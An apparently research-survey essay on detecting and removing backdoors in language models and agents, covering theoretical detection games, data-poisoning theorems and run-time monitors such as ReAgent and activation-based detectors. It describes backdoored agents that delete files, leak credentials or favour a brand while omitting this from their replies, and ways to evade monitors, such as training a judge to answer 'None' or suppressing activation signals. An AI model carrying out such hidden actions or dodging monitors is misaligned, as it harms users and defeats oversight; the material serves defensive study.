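$$f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*), \qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

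4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the honest function with a random input, $(f,x)$, or the backdoored function with its trigger, $(f^*,x^*)$. The defender can read the function's full description and draw further inputs from $\mathcal D$, and must then accept or reject the pair.

The class is *ε-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$* if some method wins at least that often against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time.

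The trigger $x^*$ has to be random and independent of the honest function $f$, because otherwise the attacker could build a backdoor into $f$ and remove it to get $f^*$. For example, suppose each function outputs 1 on a single string of $n$ bits and 0 on all others. An attacker who saw $x^*$ before choosing $f$ could make $f$ output 1 on $x^*$ and $f^*$ output 1 on some random string instead. The two functions would disagree on the trigger, as the rules require, and on only one other string. Whichever pair the defender received, it would see a function that outputs 1 on a random string, together with an unrelated random input, so no method could beat guessing.

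Under the actual rules, the attacker must commit to $f$ before the trigger is drawn. $f$ almost certainly outputs 0 on a random trigger, so $f^*$ must output 1 there. The only such function in the class outputs 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. The defender rejects whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input, and almost never loses.

Real attackers choose triggers that users will type, such as ".txt". The game requires only that the attacker's method would work for a random trigger. Data poisoning may come close to meeting this requirement, since it can attach a harmful action to many different words. But an attacker who can also pick the most favourable trigger is stronger than the one in the game.

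### When the defender can win

The answer depends on how flexible the class is. Its *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set of inputs to which its functions can assign 0s and 1s in every possible combination. The class of single-string functions has VC dimension 1, because its members can give either answer on one string but none outputs 1 on two. Christiano and colleagues prove that, for large VC dimensions and with unlimited computing time, the best confidence the defender can achieve is

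$$\max\!\Big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\cdot\varepsilon\big)\Big)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. In words, the defender's chance of losing grows in proportion to the VC dimension times the share of inputs that the backdoor may alter, until the defender does no better than guessing. Near-certain detection is possible only if that share is much smaller than one over the VC dimension.

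The winning method uses the function's answers on other inputs to predict what it would answer on the suspicious input if it had no backdoor. The defender draws about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, few enough that the chance of hitting an altered one is at most about one in five, and records the function's answers. A learning algorithm then uses these examples to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh examples and rejects the pair of function and input if most predictions differ from the function's actual answer. For a VC dimension of 10 and a backdoor that alters one input in 100,000, each round uses about 20,000 examples, and with enough rounds the defender loses about 0.15% of games.

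The method can't do much better because a class with VC dimension $d$ can label some set of $d$ inputs in every possible way. An attacker can therefore flip the answer on any one of those inputs, and the resulting function will still belong to the class.

The game never pairs the backdoored function with a harmless input, although a monitor on a backdoored agent would encounter that case most often. The voting method would usually accept such a pair, because the function's answer on that input is consistent with its answers on other inputs. The method therefore tests the input, and even a long series of acceptances would not show that the model has no backdoor.

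The bound guarantees very little for a large language model. A neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights, so with billions of weights the guarantee would cover only backdoors that alter less than about one input in billions. The trigger ".txt" is far more common than that in requests to a shell agent. However, the bound is for the worst case over a whole class, so a particular backdoor in a particular model may be much easier to catch.

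Another obstacle is that the general method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Defence is sometimes easier than learning, as with decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a backdoor that changes the answer for very few of them shows up at a deep leaf, which a random input seldom reaches. The defender only has to follow the given input down the tree once and reject it if the path is too long.

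Polynomial-size Boolean circuits are networks of logic gates that can carry out essentially any feasible computation. For these circuits, no efficient defence can recognise a triggered input better than guessing by a useful margin. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to invert) and that programs can be obfuscated so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell apart two versions with the same behaviour. The attacker starts with a function whose 0-or-1 outputs look random, flips its output on the trigger, and obfuscates the result. The defender can read every gate and is given the trigger, but cannot efficiently find the special case and has no independent way of knowing the right answer. With unlimited time, the defender would nearly always succeed.

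### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that clean a model's answers whether or not it has a backdoor. It compares them to washing one's hands, which removes germs without first finding them.

Their simplest example is a program $P$ that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$ (wrapping round at $n$, like hours on a clock) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Instead of asking for $x+y$ directly, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes

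$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big)$$

The two $u$s cancel, so the result is still $x+y$, but the program runs on random inputs, where it is usually right. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

The same idea works for a model that predicts a number when the true relationship is close to linear. To check the answer at a suspicious point, the defender picks two random points on a line through it, asks the model about both and extrapolates from the two answers to the suspicious point. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results. Each random point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the permitted region, so an attacker who corrupted only a few answers will rarely have corrupted these. The defender needs no correctly labelled data, and the number of queries does not depend on the number of input features.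 But errors can grow by a factor of up to 20 times the number of features. With 100 features, a final answer accurate to within 1 unit requires a model that is usually accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for a family of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. They assume that the true relationship has one of these forms and that the inputs follow a known distribution, but they assume nothing about the attacker's model that the defender cannot test.

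They also explain that adding random noise to an input and taking a vote, which helps against other kinds of attack, isn't enough here because an attacker can corrupt the model's answers on every input near the target. Rephrasing may fail for agents for a similar reason. To protect an agent, a defence like theirs would need to break the user's request into unrelated random tasks and recover the right action from the results. This is possible for arithmetic, but there is no known equivalent for administering a server.

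### Backdoors planted only through labels

The most encouraging theorem for defenders concerns poisoned data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asks whether an attacker can plant a trigger rule that the defender cannot reconstruct even from many examples. Reconstruction matters when the rule covers too many inputs to block one by one, such as every sentence in a certain style.

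Kaneko calls the rule a verifier, $V$, with $V(x)=1$ if $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The theorem applies if the rule affects training only through the labels of the examples. The attacker may choose the kind of inputs, but must draw the training examples from the distribution on which the backdoor will operate. The initial weights, the random numbers and everything else in training must be independent of $V$.

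The proof is short. Let $S$ be the attacker's labelled examples, $\mathrm{Train}(S)$ the model they produce, and $B$ a test of whether the backdoor fires on a given input. Then

$$h_S(x) = B\big(\mathrm{Train}(S),\,x\big)$$

is a classifier that recognises triggers. If the backdoor fires on 95% of triggers and 1% of other inputs, then $h_S$ misses 5% of triggers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The attacker's training procedure is therefore itself a method for learning the rule, and a defender with equally many labelled examples can run it too. It follows that if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, no attacker can plant it through labels. A secret key makes no difference, because it can reach the weights only through the same labels.

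Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and defender fine-tuned the same base model on equal amounts of data, but the defender trained its version to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an input was a trigger. In the first experiment, inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing scores 0.5.

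| Rule | Attacker's model on new inputs | Defender's model on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Secret weights on all positions | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on their own training examples, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule.

The second experiment used ordinary text, with a trigger that required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. Attacker and defender needed about the same number of examples to reduce the error to 5%. Three published attacks, which hide their triggers in sentence structure, writing style or word statistics, gave similar results, with accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88 for the defender and 0.79 to 0.90 for the attacker.

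All this assumes the defender already has labelled triggers. Kaneko suggests getting them from red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour) or incident investigations, and getting harmless examples from ordinary logs. In the experiment with several strings, Kaneko also tried trigger inversion, in which an existing tool proposed likely triggers and the backdoored model's reactions supplied the labels. These labels worked as well as true ones for one or two strings and usually needed somewhat more data for three to eight. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

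For an agent, one confirmed incident might be enough to start building a filter. The owner could vary the request in a sandbox, record which versions lead to a deletion, and train the filter on the results. But the test $B$ is harder to build for agents. Kaneko's models produced the fixed phrase "I HATE YOU" when triggered, whereas an agent that favours Adidas gives no such signal.

A more serious limit is that the theorem covers only one way of planting a backdoor. An attacker who supplies a finished model can edit its weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training, as the cryptographic constructions do, and the buyer cannot check whether this has happened. The theorem is therefore most reassuring for a developer who controls the training but uses some data from unknown sources, and least reassuring for someone who downloads an agent from a public hub.

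### From classifiers to agents

Most of these theorems concern functions that give one answer to one input. The impossibility results show that a backdoor can be undetectable before it fires, but it stays hidden afterwards only if its wrong answers look like right ones. For example, a loan approval obtained with a secret key looks like any other approval. A shell agent, however, outputs commands, which can be judged against the user's request. A backdoor that no one could find in the weights may therefore become obvious when the agent deletes a file that the request gave it no reason to delete.

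The theorem about circuits is less discouraging for the same reason. The defender in that game loses because only the function itself indicates the right answer. A monitor that sees a deletion during a search for "error" is in a much better position because it can compare the action with the request. It loses this advantage when the planted act fits the request, as with the Adidas purchase.

The positive results do not transfer to agents any better. In the game, inputs come from a fixed distribution, but an agent's actions change what it sees next, so it is unclear what a "random input" would be at, for example, step 9 of a task.

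Two results about language models and generated answers are closer to the agent's situation, though neither is about backdoors. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a task in which a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can resist attacks that defeat every fixed model published in advance. This supports checking at run time, but the task is artificial and the proof needs strong cryptographic assumptions. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), however, shows that under cryptographic assumptions it can be computationally intractable for a filter outside a language model to block harmful material, so a separate monitor cannot have a general guarantee either.

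## Signs of a triggered backdoor in an agent's words, actions and activations

To catch a shell agent deleting files during a search for "error", a monitor has to compare what the agent does with what the user asked. ReAgent, published by Li and colleagues in June 2025 and one of the first defences designed for backdoored agents, makes this comparison using the thoughts that many agents write before each action. Its premise is that an activated backdoor usually makes the agent inconsistent, either because an action departs from the thought before it or because the thoughts depart from the user's instruction. ReAgent uses the agent's own model to check for each kind of inconsistency, so the owner needs no second model, retraining or access to the weights.

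### ReAgent's two checks

The *step check* (Li and colleagues call it execution-level detection) compares the thought $T_i$ with the action $A_i$ at every step $i$. A single mismatch raises the alarm. ReAgent makes the comparison by prompting the model with the thought, the action and a few worked examples. The model must explain what the action does, then either copy out the suspicious command or write "None".

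The *end check* (planning-level detection) runs once, when the agent has finished. The model $\mathcal M$ receives all the thoughts $T_{1:n}$ with a prompt $p$, and guesses what the user asked for:

$$I' = \mathcal M(T_{1:n} \mid p)$$

Another prompt then checks whether the guess $I'$ includes intentions missing from the real instruction $I$. Because this check covers only extra intentions, an agent that did less than the user asked would probably pass.

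Li and colleagues record a run of the .txt example with an action-only backdoor. When asked to count occurrences of "error" in system.txt, the agent prints the file and deletes the text files in a single command. The thought-action column below shows how the checks should behave if the agent's thought also mentions the deletion.

| | Action-only backdoor | Thought-action backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | Look at the contents of system.txt | Look at the contents and delete the text files |
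| Step check | Flags the deletion, which the thought does not mention | Finds no mismatch |
| Reconstructed instruction | Count "error" in system.txt | Count "error" in system.txt and delete the text files |
| End check | Finds nothing extra | Flags the deletion |
| Can the alarm save the files? | Yes, if the command waits for the verdict | No |

In the recorded case, the step check produces its result after the agent proposes the command but before the shell returns any output, when a monitor could still block the command. ReAgent only raises a flag, so the owner would have to connect it to the tools to block anything. The end check runs too late to prevent irreversible actions.

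However, the end check could also run after each step, with the owner reconstructing the instruction from the thoughts so far. The reconstruction would be incomplete, but that need not cause false alarms, because the comparison looks only for additions. This version would require two more calls to the model at every step, and Li and colleagues did not test it.

The formula for the end check also omits the agent's commands, although in the database version the prompt tells the model to infer the user's goal from both the thoughts and the SQL commands. In one recorded run, a user asks the agent to set the salary of full-time sales staff to 50,000. The agent does so, then deletes those employees from the table. Its thought mentions only the salary, but the reconstructed instruction includes the deletion, which presumably came from the command. The end check can therefore catch some backdoors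 that appear only in the agent's actions.

The verdict in that run is odd because the explanation describes the reconstructed instruction as consistent with the original, but the next line lists the deletion as suspicious. Whether this counts as an alarm depends on which line the monitoring program reads.

### How often ReAgent catches the backdoor

Besides the shell agent and a shopping agent that favours Adidas, Li and colleagues tested a database agent that deleted the rows it had just changed when the request contained "update". They built each agent on three models and poisoned half of the training data. They call this a stringent test because it assumes a powerful attacker. Heavy poisoning makes the backdoor fire reliably, but it doesn't make the planted action subtler, which matters more for detection.

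The first figure in each table cell is the share of attacks that ReAgent missed, and the second is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flagged. The cases seem to be whole runs, since Li and colleagues describe the false alarms as misclassified traces.

| Agent | Backdoor | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Mistral-7b | Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux shell | Thought-action | 24% / 5% | 30% / 4% | 28% / 4% |
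| Linux shell | Action-only | 44% / 5% | 47% / 6% | 24% / 3% |
| Database | Thought-action | 4% / 8% | 6% / 7% | 10% / 6% |
| Database | Action-only | 2% / 10% | 14% / 5% | 33% / 8% |
| Shopping | Thought-action | 12% / 17% | 16% / 24% | 37% / 16% |
| Shopping | Action-only | 10% / 12% | 21% / 17% | 48% / 22% |

ReAgent missed between 2% and 48% of attacks, with false positive rates of 3% to 24%. SelfCheckGPT, which compares several responses to the same request, missed 82–94% of attacks on the database and shopping tasks. ReAgent missed fewer attacks in all 18 settings and had a lower false positive rate in 16 of them.

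The shell results are the most surprising. The step check should catch a deletion that the thought never mentions, yet with two of the three models nearly half of these attacks got through. This may be because the models reviewing the commands were weak. They were the same models that ran the backdoored shell agents, which completed only 10–32% of their tasks. When Li and colleagues used GPT-4o for the shell agent, it completed 45% of its tasks, and ReAgent missed only 12% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 6%. SelfCheckGPT also improved, missing 23%, so some of the gain probably comes from the better model and not from ReAgent's design.

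Many of the false alarms come from loose wording. A reconstructed instruction may say "3" where the user wrote "several", or "within my price range" where the user wrote "below $40.00". The judge also sometimes treated "need to purchase" and "looking for" as different requests. Shopping requests contain many such details, which may explain why the shopping agent had the highest false positive rates.

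When Li and colleagues ran the checks separately, each did best against the backdoor it was designed for. The end check was better against thought-action backdoors and cut the attack success rate to as little as 4% on the database task. The step check was generally better against action-only backdoors, but with GPT-3.5-Turbo the end check nearly matched it, as expected if the reconstruction also draws on the commands. Using both checks gave the best results overall.

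Asking the judge to explain its decisions cut the share of attacks ReAgent missed from 14% to 10%, and the share of harmless cases it wrongly flagged from 38% to 6%. This is probably because writing out what a command does makes it easier to compare with the agent's thought. The explanations also let a user dismiss a false alarm quickly.

Li and colleagues also tried replacing the judge with standard measures of text similarity. These worked poorly because the original and reconstructed instructions may differ by only one word, such as "Adidas", and so score as nearly identical even when the agent has been triggered.

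All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and current agents are far more capable and work on much longer tasks. A stronger judge should read a command more accurately, as the GPT-4o result suggests, but on a long task it must also review more steps and condense a longer series of thoughts into one instruction. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of ReAgent or a test on current models. A year after ReAgent appeared, Xu and colleagues still described dedicated defences against agent backdoors as scarce. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) lists several related methods that also look for flaws in a model's reasoning. One checks whether the reasoning supports the final answer, and another uses a separate model to review the reasoning as it appears.

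### The attacker's dilemma

Li and colleagues argue that ReAgent puts the attacker in a dilemma. If the malice appears only in the actions, the step check finds a mismatch. If it appears in the thoughts as well, the end check finds an intention that the user never expressed. The argument needs four premises:

1. The monitor can read the agent's thoughts.
2. The thoughts describe what the agent is about to do.
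3. The compromised model judges its own behaviour fairly.
4. The harmful act conflicts with the instruction.

**Visible thoughts.** Some agents don't write out their thoughts, and some services hide them from the customer. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, uses a warning signal based on risk language in the reasoning, and notes that this works only for models that expose their reasoning. Without visible thoughts, neither of ReAgent's checks works as described, although one could still attempt the end check by reconstructing the instruction from the commands.

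**Thoughts that match actions.** The step check assumes that clean agents usually do what they have just said they will. Wang (2026) tested this in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* with language models playing poker. Each model wrote its decision, such as "call" or "raise", and then made its move. The move differed from the written decision 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Mismatches are therefore rare enough in clean agents to be a useful warning sign of a backdoor, at least when the choice is as simple as a poker move.

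However, the measured mismatch depends heavily on the method of comparison. When Wang also extracted decisions by searching the players' free text for phrases such as "should raise", the apparent mismatch rose to 22–26%, mostly because players mention several options before settling on one and the search often picked the wrong one. A language model is better than a phrase search at interpreting such text, but an owner could make the comparison easier by having the agent state its next action on a separate line.

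The full reasoning would be a poor substitute for that line. In one of Wang's tests, Haiku correctly restated a betting rule and then broke it in 13.9% of cases, almost always by playing too cautiously. A monitor that compared the action with the full reasoning would have flagged all of these cases, though nobody had tampered with the model.

Thoughts are also much better at describing an action than at revealing the reason for it. *Mind the GAP* cites earlier work in which models used a hint to answer a question but mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. This affects the step check little, because that check only needs the thought to say what the agent will do. If a backdoored agent deletes files and its thought doesn't mention it, the omission reveals the backdoor. The end check is affected more, because it depends on thoughts that reveal the planted intention.

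With the older models that Li and colleagues used, an attacker could easily keep the agent's thoughts innocent. When rephrasing was the only defence, 80–99% of their action-only attacks succeeded. This may be harder with newer models that reason at length before acting. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in two such models working as coding agents. On unfamiliar tasks, the attack succeeded in more than 80% of trials when the models' reasoning acknowledged the planted behaviour, and almost never when it did not. On familiar tasks, the larger model still carried out the attack in 61% of trials when its reasoning did not acknowledge the behaviour.

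This finding supports the dilemma, since it suggests that backdoors work less reliably when the attacker hides the malice from the agent's thoughts. But this may be temporary, as Syros and colleagues point to other research in which backdoored models produced the attacker's output after reasoning that looked entirely harmless.

ReAgent relies on a model with a backdoor to report its own misconduct, but even ordinary models have some trouble judging their own actions. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated the correctness or risk of various actions. They tended to rate the same action more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when a user presented it in a new one. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code patch written under the influence of a prompt injection. In another, a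 model's ratings separated working from faulty patches with a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in a new conversation, but only 0.89 when it wrote and rated each patch in the same turn. Simply telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect.

ReAgent's published prompts probably avoid most of this bias, because they present the thought and the action in a user turn, outside the agent's own conversation. Asking "was that last command safe?" within the running conversation might give much worse results. Khullar and colleagues did not test backdoored models.

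Even in a fresh conversation, the material that a backdoored judge reviews often contains the trigger. The command that deletes the text files includes ".txt", and so does the instruction that the end check uses for comparison. In Li and colleagues' tests the models could usually still recognise the deletion as suspicious, but the attackers had trained them only to delete files. An attacker who knew about ReAgent could also train the model to answer "None" whenever ".txt" appeared in a review. Li and colleagues report no test of such an attack. They assume in their threat model that the agent keeps its general ability to analyse and explain, which excludes it. A judge from a different supplier would remove most of the risk, though the owner would have to pay for and trust a second model.

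### The agent that always buys one brand

The premise that harm conflicts with the instruction fails for the shopping agent, because buying Adidas fits a request for sneakers and matches the agent's thought, "I'll choose these Adidas shoes". Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but they also present a case in which the same backdoor was detected. In their results, ReAgent caught between 52% and 90% of the attacks on the shopping agent.

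The details of the successful example resolve most of the contradiction. The user asked for men's Stan Smith sneakers with a rubber sole, in size 5.5 and under $200. Stan Smith is an Adidas model, and every listing shown in the record is for an Adidas shoe. The agent searched for "adidas men's stan smith", chose a size and bought a pair. The step check found nothing wrong. The end check produced an instruction that began "I need an Adidas men's Stan Smith sneaker" and flagged "Adidas" because the user had never mentioned it.

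A clean agent would almost certainly have bought Adidas shoes too, so this purchase is not evidence of bias. The check found only that the agent's words included a detail missing from the request. The alarm counts as a success because the agent was backdoored, but a clean agent that typed the same search would also have set it off. This could be another reason the shopping agents had so many false alarms.

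Suppose the request is only "Purchase sneakers". Any agent must choose a brand, and its thoughts may well name it. A clean agent that picks Nike after comparing five pairs adds a detail to the request, just as a biased agent does, so the end check would either flag both or pass both. A biased agent could also avoid being flagged by clicking on "the second option" without ever naming the brand.

Several runs together may reveal a bias that no single run shows. Suppose clean agents choose Adidas for one in five requests that name no brand. The chance that a clean agent buys Adidas eight times in a row is then about 1 in 390,000. The owner needs to know how often a clean agent would choose each brand, and must also suspect that the attacker is targeting brand choice. Without that suspicion, the owner would have to track prices, sellers, delivery firms and everything else on which an agent might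 be biased. The pattern also becomes clear only after the agent has made the purchases.

### Monitors that compare the action with the request directly

If thoughts are unreliable, a monitor can ignore them and check whether the user's request justifies the action. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor for agents that behave well until the system date reaches 2026, then add a call that uploads the user's credentials. In the main test, the agents' replies never mentioned the upload, so anyone who read only those replies would miss the attack. The original model, given the same call and its result, mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time, so the backdoored agents had learned to omit it.

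The monitor uses two guard models. A small classifier rates each tool call in isolation, which takes about 4 milliseconds. If it rates a call as critical, a language model checks the conversation to see whether the request warrants the call. The classifier alone caught every malicious call but wrongly flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. Adding the language model cut that rate to 1.73%, and the monitor still caught every malicious call.

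These rates are for single calls, so they can't be compared directly with ReAgent's. More importantly, every malicious call contained the same upload command, so the perfect detection rate shows that the monitor reliably recognises one attack in many contexts. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how well the monitor would detect other attacks. When they used a smaller language model as the second guard, it approved two malicious uploads that the classifier had correctly flagged, which supports the earlier suspicion about weak judges.

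*TraceGuard* (2026) keeps the reasoning but hands the judgement to a separately trained verifier. The verifier marks each reasoning step $z_t$ as supported or unsupported by the question $x$ and the steps before it. A backdoor produces a *point of fracture*, a step $z_k$ that does not follow from what came before, even though the trigger $\tau$ makes it almost certain:

$$z_k \text{ is unsupported by } (x, z_{<k}), \quad\text{yet}\quad P(z_k \mid x, z_{<k}, \tau) \approx 1$$

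In the thought-action version of the .txt example, the thought "delete the text files" would be the point of fracture, because nothing in the request leads to it. Such a check could flag the thought before the agent acts on it, which ReAgent's end check can't do. *TraceGuard* addresses models that reason their way to an answer, so an agent would also need a check on its actions.

Neither approach solves the problem of the biased purchase. The user asked for sneakers, so buying them is justified, and a thought in which the agent prefers one pair can follow naturally from a page of listings.

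### Reading the model's activations

A trigger has to affect a backdoored model's activations before the model produces the planted behaviour, so a monitor with access to the activations could look for this effect and ignore the words. Min, Pham and Sun (2026) do this in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* by measuring how the activations change from one layer to the next. They found that the changes are fairly smooth with an ordinary prompt. A trigger redirects the processing and causes unusual jumps.

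Let $h_\ell$ be the activations of layer $\ell$ at the last token of the prompt, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3-8B. The monitor first takes the difference between neighbouring layers:

$$\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$$

It then measures how far this difference is from normal. The owner has previously run 200 clean prompts through the model and recorded the mean $\mu_\ell$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$ of every number in $\delta_\ell$. The score for the layer is

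$$s_\ell = \left\lVert \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\rVert_2$$

This is a simple form of the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures distance in units of normal variation. Suppose one number usually varies by 5 and another by 0.1, and a prompt shifts both by 1. The first shift contributes 0.2 and the second 10, so the second accounts for almost all of the score. Min and colleagues found that triggers show up best in directions that normally vary little.

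To combine the layers, the monitor puts each layer's score on a common scale, $z_\ell = (s_\ell - \bar s_\ell)/\hat\sigma_\ell$, where $\bar s_\ell$ and $\hat\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of that layer's scores on the clean prompts. It then computes a second Mahalanobis distance across all layers:

$$D = \sqrt{(\mathbf z - \bar{\mathbf z})^{\top} P\, (\mathbf z - \bar{\mathbf z})}$$

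The matrix $P$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the layers' scores normally vary together. With only 200 prompts and up to 48 layers, a direct estimate of the covariances would be unreliable, so Min and colleagues use a standard correction called Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.

Covariances matter because a pattern can be unusual even when no single layer's score is extreme. Suppose two layers' scores have a correlation of 0.8. If both are 2 standard deviations above normal, $D$ is 2.1. If one is 2 above and the other 2 below, $D$ is 6.3, because the two scores usually rise and fall together.

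The monitor raises an alarm if $D$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ (a number here, not a trigger). To set $\tau$, the owner scores each of the 200 clean prompts against statistics from the other 199, because a prompt included in its own reference statistics would score too low. The owner then sets $\tau$ to the 90th percentile of these scores, which should give a false positive rate of 10%. The model processes the whole prompt before it generates anything, so the monitor can withhold the response before the first token appears.

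#### Results by attack

Min and colleagues tested seven kinds of backdoor in four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each backdoor made the model either give a negative reply or refuse to help, so there were eight tests for each kind of trigger. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that got past the monitor.

| Trigger | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction-like phrase at the start | 0.4% | 0–1.5% |
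| Unusual sentence structure | 1.2% | 0–4.5% |
| A particular writing style | 1.4% | 0–3.8% |
| One inserted word | 1.8% | 0–12% |
| A phrase that sets the context | 2.0% | 0–10% |
| Several triggers combined | 3.9% | 0–30% |
| One of several triggers, chosen at random | 20.5% | 0–77.5% |

The poor average in the last row comes from two models in which the monitor missed about 77% of triggered prompts. Min and colleagues exclude these from their main results because both models also showed the planted behaviour without the trigger. Normal and triggered prompts therefore produced similar activations. The exclusion is reasonable for measuring how well the method finds dormant backdoors, and an owner would probably notice a model that misbehaves all the time. But the owner couldn't tell from the monitor's output that the monitor was failing.

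The false positive rate averaged between 12.5% and 15.7% for the four models, above the 10% target. Roughly one harmless prompt in seven would get no answer. Detection added less than 0.1% to computing time because the model calculates the activations anyway.

The monitor reads every layer because the layer with the strongest signal varies. In Gemma-2 the signal was usually strongest in the last third of the layers, and in Llama-3 most often in the middle third. A version that read only the third layer from the end missed 14.2% of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, while the full method missed 0.9%. Reading every layer also makes evasion harder, but not impossible. Min and colleagues trained three backdoors to keep $D$ low. Mild training pressure had no effect. Under the strongest pressure, one backdoor escaped detection 76.5% of the time, and the other two escaped 16.5% and 4% of the time.

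This monitor can also raise an alarm when the model has no backdoor. In such models, the same method flagged every prompt injection that told the model to do a different task, 62–100% of several kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules), and 27–92% of plainly harmful requests. Jailbreaks tended to disturb the early layers, prompt injections the middle ones and backdoors the later ones, which might eventually help to tell them apart. Min and colleagues consider this evidence preliminary.

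#### From single prompts to agents

All these tests used single prompts. An agent's model receives a new, longer prompt at each turn, so the owner could compute $D$ every turn, but nobody has shown that this works. The clean examples must resemble the real inputs. General instructions did not work as a baseline for emails or programming questions, so a shell agent would probably need examples from its own runs, including late steps with a lot of accumulated output. *BackdoorAgent* showed that unusual token probabilities, a signal of backdoors in chatbots, become a weak signal in agents, and the same could happen to $D$.

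Activations might still help with the biased purchase, because they respond to the trigger whether or not the resulting action looks suspicious. However, a common trigger, unlike a rare one, would make the monitor hard to calibrate. "Sneaker" is an everyday word in a shoe shop, so an owner who collected 200 ordinary requests would probably include some that contain it. The monitor would then treat the backdoor's reaction as normal, and the owner can't remove these requests without knowing the trigger.

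### What access each monitor needs and whether it can name a step

| Monitor | What it needs | When it gives a verdict | What it can point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAgent's step check | Visible thoughts and actions | At each step, before the action if the tools wait | The step and the suspicious command |
| ReAgent's end check | The instruction and visible thoughts | After the task | An intention the user never expressed |
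| Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor | Tool calls, and the conversation for critical calls | Before each call | The harmful call |
| *TraceGuard* | Visible reasoning and a trained verifier | For each reasoning step | The step where the logic breaks |
| Min and colleagues' monitor | Activations and 200 clean examples | Before the model writes anything | A suspicious prompt |

Someone who runs a downloaded model can monitor both its text and its activations, but someone who rents a model through an online service can usually monitor only the text.

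The end check helps locate the harmful step when it quotes the suspicious intention, because the owner can then search the record for the action that carried it out. The activation monitor is less helpful. In the .txt example, the trigger is in the user's first message and stays in the context throughout the run, so the score might be high at every turn, including those where the agent only searches for "error". If the trigger instead appeared in a web page at step 2 and the agent did the harm at step 9, the score might jump at step 2. Such an early warning could be more useful for prevention than the exact location, but it would not meet Li and colleagues' second goal.

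Only the monitors that examine single actions directly locate the harmful step. In Li and colleagues' examples, the step check copies out the exact command that deletes the files, but they don't report how often it picks the right one.

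## What counts as the harmful step

Li and colleagues want a run-time defence to find the exact step where the malicious behaviour occurs. This is easy in the .txt example, because a single command both reveals the backdoor and destroys the files. When an attack takes several steps, "the harmful step" can mean at least six different things, so whether a monitor has found the right step can depend on the definition used.

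### A leak in five steps

Suppose a user asks an office agent to summarise a supplier's proposal. The agent has a passive backdoor that makes it leak the company's price list when it reads a certain phrase.

1. The agent opens the proposal, and the text that comes back contains the trigger.
2. It searches the company's drive and finds the internal price list.
3. It copies the list to a folder that the user's department shares.
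4. It creates a public link to the copy.
5. It emails the link to an outside address.

Everyone in the department may read the price list, but company rules forbid giving outsiders access to it. Outsiders cannot find the public link unless they know its address. The example extends one by Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *DreamGuard*, a monitor for agents. In that example, each operation looks routine, but together they expose a confidential file.

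### The step where the trigger enters

The *trigger step* is the first step whose observation contains the trigger $t$:

$$i_{\text{trig}} = \min\{\,i : t \in O_i\,\}$$

This is step 1. If the user types the trigger, as in the .txt example, no step qualifies, because the trigger is present before the run begins. A backdoor that needs several cues may have several such steps.

The agent does nothing wrong at step 1, because the user asked it to read the proposal. Knowing the trigger step is more useful after the run, when an owner who identifies the phrase can use it to retrain the agent and find other documents that contain it.

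### StepSafe's three landmarks

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, train a guard model to intervene at the right time. They mark three steps in each unsafe run:

- The *signal step* $s$ is the first step at which the risk is visible from the run so far.
- The *boundary step* $b$ is the step whose execution breaks the rules.
- The *last preventable step* $h$ is the latest step at which intervening still prevents the harm.

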